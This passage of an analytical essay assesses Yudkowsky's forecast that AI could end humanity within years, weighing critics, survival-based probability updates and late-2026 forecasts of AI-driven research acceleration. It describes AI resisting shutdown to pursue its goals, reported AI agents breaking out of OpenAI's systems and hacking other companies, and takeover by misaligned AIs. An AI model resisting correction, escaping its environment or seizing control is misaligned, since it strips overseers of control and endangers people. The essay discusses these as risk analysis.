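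Some readers did take up that case. One asked how an AI would kill everyone. Another suggested that it could hack a nuclear submarine, and was told that the safeguards keeping a human in control are almost certainly electrical, so someone would have to rewire them in person. A different commenter thought an AI could use smartphones to turn people against one another, which would not require any rewiring. But the same commenter had never seen a good explanation of why an AI would want to get rid of humanity, since presumably nobody would program it with a survival instinct.

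Yudkowsky's answer is that nobody has to. An AI with almost any ambitious goal is more likely to achieve it if it stays switched on and controls more resources, so it has a reason to resist people who might unplug it. This argument holds only if the AI pursues its goals single-mindedly over long periods. People disagree about whether trained systems will do that, and the thread barely covered the question.

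One sceptical reader wrote that human-level AI was "not even on the very distant horizon". Another didn't expect a machine with even a minimal level of understanding in the next 50 years. Neither explained their timeline any more than Yudkowsky had explained his.

Others dismissed the warning as a familiar one. "Fifteen years ago it was nanotechnology", wrote one, who may not have known that Yudkowsky had been among those worried about it. His nanotechnology forecast has also been misreported. *If Anyone Builds it, Everyone Dies review* (Currier, 2025) quotes the Guardian's review of Yudkowsky's book, which says that Yudkowsky once expected nanotechnology to destroy humanity "no later than 2010". Yudkowsky's date was for the technology's arrival, and he expected the destruction to follow.

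Much of the thread was about capitalism. The commenter who started this discussion argued that wealth and power reinforce each other, so once machines can do everything at almost no cost, a handful of people will own them and use robot police to keep everyone else out. Some replied that governments can break the cycle by regulating monopolies. Others argued over whether manufacturing progress or the workers' movement had brought about the five-day week.

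One pessimist thought automation would leave about a tenth of today's routine office workers in their jobs. An opponent pointed out that the mass unemployment people had predicted the previous spring had not happened, "not even on a very small scale". The pessimist's side replied that the process would take 10 to 30 years.

These readers were responding to the neo-luddites' half of the article, not rebutting Yudkowsky, and plenty of critics still prefer that half. In Salon's *AI doomerism is misplaced* (2026), the interviewer suggested to the writer Cory Doctorow that his book treats AI as mostly a labour issue. Doctorow agreed that he was describing a labour issue, but said the book did more than one thing.

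### Malik's criticism and the question of motive

Kenan Malik's March 2024 Observer essay is part of the wider debate about AI, but it mentions neither Lamont's article nor Yudkowsky.

Malik begins with H. G. Wells's 1914 novel *The World Set Free*, in which atomic bombs small enough to fit in a handbag destroy much of the world, and an educated elite then imposes a world government without asking anyone. One of its leaders, King Egbert, says that "the governed will show their consent by silence". Malik calls it the "Egbert manoeuvre" when people claim that a technology is so dangerous that a select few must control it, beyond the reach of democratic pressure.

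Malik's main example is OpenAI, which began as a charity promising to benefit everyone. It kept the workings of ChatGPT hidden, and Ilya Sutskever, then its chief scientist, defended the secrecy by saying that people could use the technology to do great harm. But in emails that OpenAI released during a lawsuit by Elon Musk, Sutskever told Musk that it was "totally OK to not share the science", and Musk replied "Yup". Malik concludes that fear has become a cover for avoiding scrutiny.

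The emails show that the founders never intended to be fully open, but not that the fear was a pretence. People who sincerely worried about misuse would also have planned to keep secrets.

Even if the fear were a pretence, the danger could be real. The effect of a warning on a listener's beliefs depends on how much likelier the speaker is to give it when the danger exists:

odds after the warning = odds before × P(warning if danger) / P(warning if no danger)

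Suppose a company would talk about extinction in either case, because it makes the product sound powerful or keeps regulators friendly. The two probabilities are then equal, the fraction is 1, and the odds don't change. Malik has given readers a good reason to ignore what the companies say about extinction, but not a reason to think extinction less likely. The Guardian's reviewer wrote that you can be "a serial doom-monger, and still be right", which makes the same point about Yudkowsky's character.

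In April 2024 MIRI was planning its first fundraiser since 2019, and alarming forecasts may well help with donations. Donors can take this possible motive into account, but they still have to decide whether the argument is any good.

Some opponents of the extinction argument separate these questions. *How anti-AI propaganda hurts the public*, a letter from the education company DeepLearning.AI, expresses respect for people who sincerely fear extinction, while deeply disagreeing with them. It criticises organisations that survey the public to find out which messages turn people against AI, and the lobbyists, politicians, companies and individuals who spread those messages, some of them for attention, profit or influence over regulators. A harsher view is that sincerity makes little difference. In *Here Lies Humanity, Dead by Fancy Autocomplete*, Karpf praises "The Useful Idiots of AI Doomsaying",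 Adam Becker's review of Yudkowsky's book in The Atlantic. The phrase "useful idiot" implies that people who sincerely predict doom can still help AI companies advertise. That may be so, but a warning that benefits the companies could still be correct.

To show that there is no danger, Malik needs an argument about the machines, and his is short. He writes that chatbots are very good at predicting the next word, have negligible understanding of the world and "are not about to extinguish humanity". Yudkowsky had said much the same about ChatGPT in 2023, but the two disagree about what comes after it. Malik writes that "we are a long way from 'superintelligent' machines", which is also a timeline, though a vaguer one than Yudkowsky's.

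Malik's worry about democracy applies to Yudkowsky more than the charge of evading scrutiny does. An alliance of states that tracked every graphics processor and bombed anyone who broke the rules would hold great power, and citizens would have good reason to ask who had agreed to it. But Yudkowsky would also ban large training runs by the alliance's own governments, so no select few would control the technology.

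## How the forecast stands in December 2026

Yudkowsky's shortest figure, two years, which he offered only as a possibility, ran out on 17 February 2026. His five-year figure runs to February 2029 and his ten-year figure to February 2034, so most of his range is still ahead.

### How much survival counts against it

A numerical test has to supply the probabilities that Yudkowsky didn't give. Take again the illustrative bell curve on a logarithmic scale, with a 10 percent chance of the event within two years, a 90 percent chance within ten and a median of about 4.5 years. The article is now 2.8 years old, and the chance that the event would have happened by this point is

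Φ(ln(2.8 / 4.47) / 0.63) ≈ 23%

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution and 0.63 is the width that fits the two percentages. Even a firm believer in this curve would have given better than three to one on being alive today.

Compare someone who expected a constant yearly risk with a median of 50 years, the figure Yudkowsky was contrasting with his own. That person's chance of surviving t years is 2^(−t/50). Survival favours whichever view made it likelier, in proportion to the ratio between them:

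| Date | Survival on the short curve | Survival with a 50-year median | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2026 | 77% | 96% | 1.25 to 1 |
| February 2029 | 43% | 93% | about 2 to 1 |
| February 2034 | 10% | 87% | about 9 to 1 |

Someone who gave the two views equal weight in February 2024 should now give the longer one about 55 percent. Survival until 2034 would raise that to about 90 percent. Survival also moves the shorter forecast later. Someone who held it in 2024 had a median of August 2028 and should now have a median of about mid-2029. A forecaster whose date slips by eleven months in nearly three years isn't necessarily changing the prediction to avoid being wrong.

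If an extinction forecast came true, nobody would be left to score it, so every forecast people can check has either failed or not yet come due, however dangerous the period was. The doomsayers' record of being wrong is therefore not very reassuring. Anyone who wants to test Yudkowsky's forecast before 2034 has to use earlier signs, such as how capable AI systems are and how much of the research on improving AI they do themselves.

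### What Yudkowsky has said since

Yudkowsky's clearest later statement on timing is in *The Problem* (Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues, 2025), an introduction to AI risk that he wrote with five others for MIRI. The six wrote that they "would be uncomfortable ruling out" AI more capable than any human within "the next year or two", and would be "moderately surprised" if it were still two decades away. MIRI first put this online in February 2025, so the two years end in February 2027 and the two decades in 2045.

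That is much looser than two to ten years. On the illustrative curve, the chance of waiting until 2045 is less than 1 percent, so a wait that long would be more than moderately surprising. Yudkowsky's timeline may have lengthened, or the six authors may have settled on wording they could all accept. They were also estimating when a capability would arrive, whereas the Guardian remark may have been about the end of humanity.

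The title of the book he published with Soares in September 2025, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, is a conditional that could be true even if nobody built a superintelligence for a century. The case for a ban doesn't depend on a date either. If you can't rule out that the next model will kill everyone, that is reason enough to stop.

A year later, Yudkowsky, So8res (Soares's username) and Sabien (2026) published an anniversary post in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. It begins "In celebration of still being alive and fighting" and reviews the year's events. Anthropic found in March 2026 that its Mythos model could hack at the level of a nation state. In May, AI agents started breaking loose inside OpenAI, and by July they were hacking other companies. The review gives no date for superintelligence. Yudkowsky still gives loose bounds on timing, but he doesn't appear to have repeated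 the five-year figure.

The break-outs are early signs consistent with the forecast, since agents did things their makers didn't want in places they weren't supposed to reach. But an agent that can get out of one company's systems is still far from impossible to stop, and the incidents provide little evidence about the forecast's timing.

### Time until what?

Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, complained in November that people comparing timelines are often talking about different events. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There’s No Time*, listed six:

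- the development of an AI with some particular ability
- an effect on the physical world
- the point of no return, after which human decisions can't in practice change the outcome
- AI taking over AI research, with humans out of the loop
- a visible takeover, with AIs clearly in charge
- the physical death of every human being

The five-year remark could refer to extinction itself or to the point of no return. Mowshowitz expects people to gradually lose the ability to change course, in which case they might not notice the point of no return when it passes. Survival would then be a poor test of the forecast, because people could still be alive after extinction had become unavoidable.

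Nearly all the forecasts that experts published in November 2026 concern abilities or takeovers. Few of them give a date for everyone's death.

### The estimate behind the new forecasts

Most of these forecasts rely on an investigation by METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do. Between August and October 2026, METR examined internal data at Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, to find out how much AI was speeding up AI research there. It used Anthropic's index of performance on tasks whose answers can be checked. According to EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026), Anthropic's scores had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other calculation methods gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80 percent of the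 current acceleration, but it had no decisive evidence, and Anthropic's staff disagreed about AI's share.

Cotra (2026) explained in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that doubling the pace of progress takes much more than doubling the pace of the researchers. (Ajeya Cotra, whose 2052 median Yudkowsky attacked in 2021, now works at METR, though not on this investigation.) AI improves through bigger training runs and better algorithms. Training runs weren't growing any faster, so better algorithms had to supply all the extra speed. If algorithms had supplied half of past progress, they would now have to improve three times as fast to double the overall pace.

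Finding better algorithms takes researchers' labour and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally and computing power is fixed, labour has to grow as the square of the speed-up, so finding them two to three times as fast takes four to nine times the labour. The easy ideas also run out sooner, which raises the figure to perhaps ten times. Some Anthropic staff guessed twelve in informal polls, but METR gave those polls little weight because the staff had hardly deliberated. Cotra wrote that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation gives superintelligence within a year.

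METR saw no bottleneck that would prevent AI R&D from accelerating further, according to Mowshowitz (2026) in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, but Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that the company removed most of the evidence METR's investigators had found most informative. Whether the acceleration will compound is the most important question, and outsiders therefore have to take the answer largely on trust. METR also warned that Anthropic's models might be overfitted to the benchmarks, and that the company's slow progress in earlier years might make the acceleration look larger than it is.

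In April, Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) also found acceleration on three of four measures, but attributed it to reasoning models, which work through a problem in steps before answering. These are an ordinary technical advance that doesn't require AIs to be doing the research. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026), Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues added that the abilities that matter for AI research are getting harder to measure, which would make the early signs less clear as they become more important.

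### The forecasts of November 2026

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group known for its AI 2027 scenario, revised its timelines within days of METR's report. Paul Christiano, who took the other side of Yudkowsky's Olympiad bet, gave his forecast in an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (*Paul Christiano*, 2026). Later that month, Patel brought together Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project and Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind (*AI researchers debate what we should do next*, 2026).

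| Forecaster | Event | By when | Probability | Condition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Project | Superhuman AI researcher | End of 2027 | "Likely" | No substantial deliberate slowdown |
| AI Futures Project | AI better than top experts at virtually all tasks | End of 2027 | 35–65% | No substantial deliberate slowdown |
| Christiano | Superintelligence | November 2027 | About 1 in 3 | Developers don't slow down |
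| Christiano | AI takeover | November 2027 | Nearer 10% than 1% | None stated |
| Kokotajlo | Intelligence explosion that produces AI more competent than any human expert | End of 2028 | Over 50% | None stated |
| Erdil | The same | End of 2028 | About 20% | None stated |
| Erdil | Full automation | 2040 | 50% | None stated |

In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) define a superhuman AI researcher as, roughly, a system so good that a company would rather rely on it alone than on the world's best human researchers working without AI. They estimated that AI had sped up progress 1.7-fold and projected this forward in several ways. Their simple extrapolations put the superhuman researcher between July 2027 and mid-2028, and their full model, adjusted to match the 1.7-fold figure, put it in February 2027. Mowshowitz thought the chance of one in 2027 was somewhat under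 50 percent and worried that some people were overreacting.

These forecasters' dates moved later during 2025, then earlier in 2026. FutureSearch, which worked on the original AI 2027 timeline, records that by January 2026 Kokotajlo's median for an AI that outperforms the best engineers at AI companies had moved to late 2029, and Eli Lifland's to early 2032. In August 2026, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead gave medians between November 2027 and January 2030 for an AI that a company would rather keep than its human programmers (*Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, 2026). Three months later, they all expected a superhuman researcher, which is a harder milestone, in 2027.

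Even on its most aggressive settings, the August model gave less than a 4 percent chance of a speed-up as large as the one Lifland and colleagues now infer. A surprise that big is a good reason to change a forecast, but also to be wary of the next forecast from a similar model. Lifland and colleagues admit they haven't worked out why the old model failed.

Recent experience favours people who expected fast progress. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored eighteen months of forecasts and found that superforecasters, the public and AI experts had all expected progress to be slower than it was. Only the heads of AI companies had mostly been too optimistic, and only slightly. In December 2024 the median AI researcher expected AI to solve a mathematics problem of Millennium Prize difficulty in about 2054. AI seems to have solved one in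 September 2026. That also makes the researchers' median of 2047 for human-level AI, from the 2023 survey, look late. But most forecasters correctly expected no large effect on economic output or employment by now.

### The sceptics

Erdil and Kokotajlo agree about a lot, including the need for a plan, but differ over whether AI can keep accelerating its own development with a fixed stock of chips and a roughly fixed amount of real-world data. In the scenario Erdil doubts, better AIs use the same resources more efficiently to produce still better AIs, and this cycle continues long enough to achieve perhaps ten years of progress in six months. He put the chance of this at 10 to 20 percent over the next three years because he thinks the evidence is too weak to justify a higher estimate. Kokotajlo expects today's weaknesses, such as needing far more data than a person to learn something, to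 disappear fairly quickly once AIs run the research.

Tadepalli (2026) at first largely endorsed METR's findings, but on reflection argued in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027* that they concern only the automation of AI research. Developers may need data from other fields to go from automated AI research to AI that beats top experts at everything, and nobody can collect that data quickly. METR's report doesn't address this, so people who already expected progress to stall at that stage have no reason to change their minds. He also thinks extra computing power for experiments probably explains some of the acceleration. This is a good criticism of the jump to superintelligence in 2027, but it doesn't rule out 2029 or 2034.

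METR gave a similar warning about its own evidence, EconoTimes reports, saying that scores on Anthropic's index may not reflect progress on broader, less well-defined work. Running a business and seizing control of a country are both that kind of work, so fast progress on the index doesn't necessarily mean that economic upheaval or a takeover will come soon.

The computer scientist Cal Newport criticised Yudkowsky's reasoning more directly after hearing him discuss the book with Ezra Klein. In *Why Are We Talking About Superintelligence?*, Newport (2025) complained that Yudkowsky went straight to why superintelligence would be deadly and never explained how anyone would build it. He compared this to lecturing on fences for a cloned Tyrannosaurus before anybody can clone one. Newport thinks that after ChatGPT, people who had long asked what would happen *if* superintelligence existed began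 asking what would happen *when* it did.

One reader, who researches the safety of superintelligence and doubts that chatbots will lead to it, replied that people plan all the time for things that might happen in twenty years. He wrote that if tens of thousands of experts were spending billions on cloning a Tyrannosaurus, it would be sensible to discuss fences. He also thought Newport had misheard Yudkowsky, whose point was that researchers will look for another method if chatbots fall short.

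The reader is right that the danger deserves attention even if its date is unknown. But "people will find a method eventually" doesn't justify a five-year timeline, so Newport's complaint is a fair objection to the timeline. His technical evidence has held up less well. He wrote that the best coding models struggled to produce much beyond basic demos, but within a year agents were routinely doing programming tasks that take people hours. His claim that nobody knew how to make AI that could build cutting-edge systems on its own has held up better, since METR found that AIs had yet to carry out major model-training tasks independently.

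Jacob Coxon, a former Anthropic employee, told the broadcaster Anderson Cooper that humanity might not be here in five years. Gary Marcus, a longtime critic of AI hype, replied in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans* (2026) that this would not happen by 2030. Unlike Yudkowsky's forecast, this denial could be confirmed if it proved correct, because people would still be alive. Marcus has underestimated AI before. As Todd notes, he called a prediction about its progress in mathematics "pure fantasy", and the prediction seems to have come true.

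### From capable AI to extinction

If a superhuman AI researcher arrives in 2027, as the AI Futures Project predicts, that alone won't prove Yudkowsky's forecast right. Bensinger and colleagues set out the case for doom as a series of claims: AI won't stop at human level, a superintelligence will very probably pursue goals, those goals will very probably be the wrong ones, and building such a system would be lethal. The new evidence bears mainly on the first claim, because an index of checkable tasks can't show what goals a future system will have.

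Kokotajlo and Erdil spent part of their discussion on how much it matters that current AIs mostly seem to be nice. More powerful systems might also be nice, or AIs might be nice only as long as people can correct them. Nobody has tested either possibility on a superintelligence. An earlier arrival date leaves less time for safety research, but it doesn't settle which possibility is true.

People with similar timelines disagree about the outcome. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, paraphrases Christiano as giving a 50 percent chance of disaster if developers press ahead as fast as they can, whereas Yudkowsky is close to certain of it. Kokotajlo, whose timelines are among the shortest, rejected Patel's suggestion that he expects everyone to be dead within a few years. He expects that, without a substantial slowdown, people will probably lose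 control to misaligned AIs. That leaves open what such AIs would do with people and how long that would take, given the factories and laboratories they would need.

A slowdown could also affect how Yudkowsky's forecast is scored. Christiano wants the companies to pause work on better algorithms until they can protect their systems from theft, and Lifland and colleagues want an industry-wide pause followed by an international agreement. Yudkowsky may have meant his remark to apply only if nobody stopped AI development. In that case, if governments imposed a halt in 2027 and it held, humanity's survival to 2034 would not count against him.
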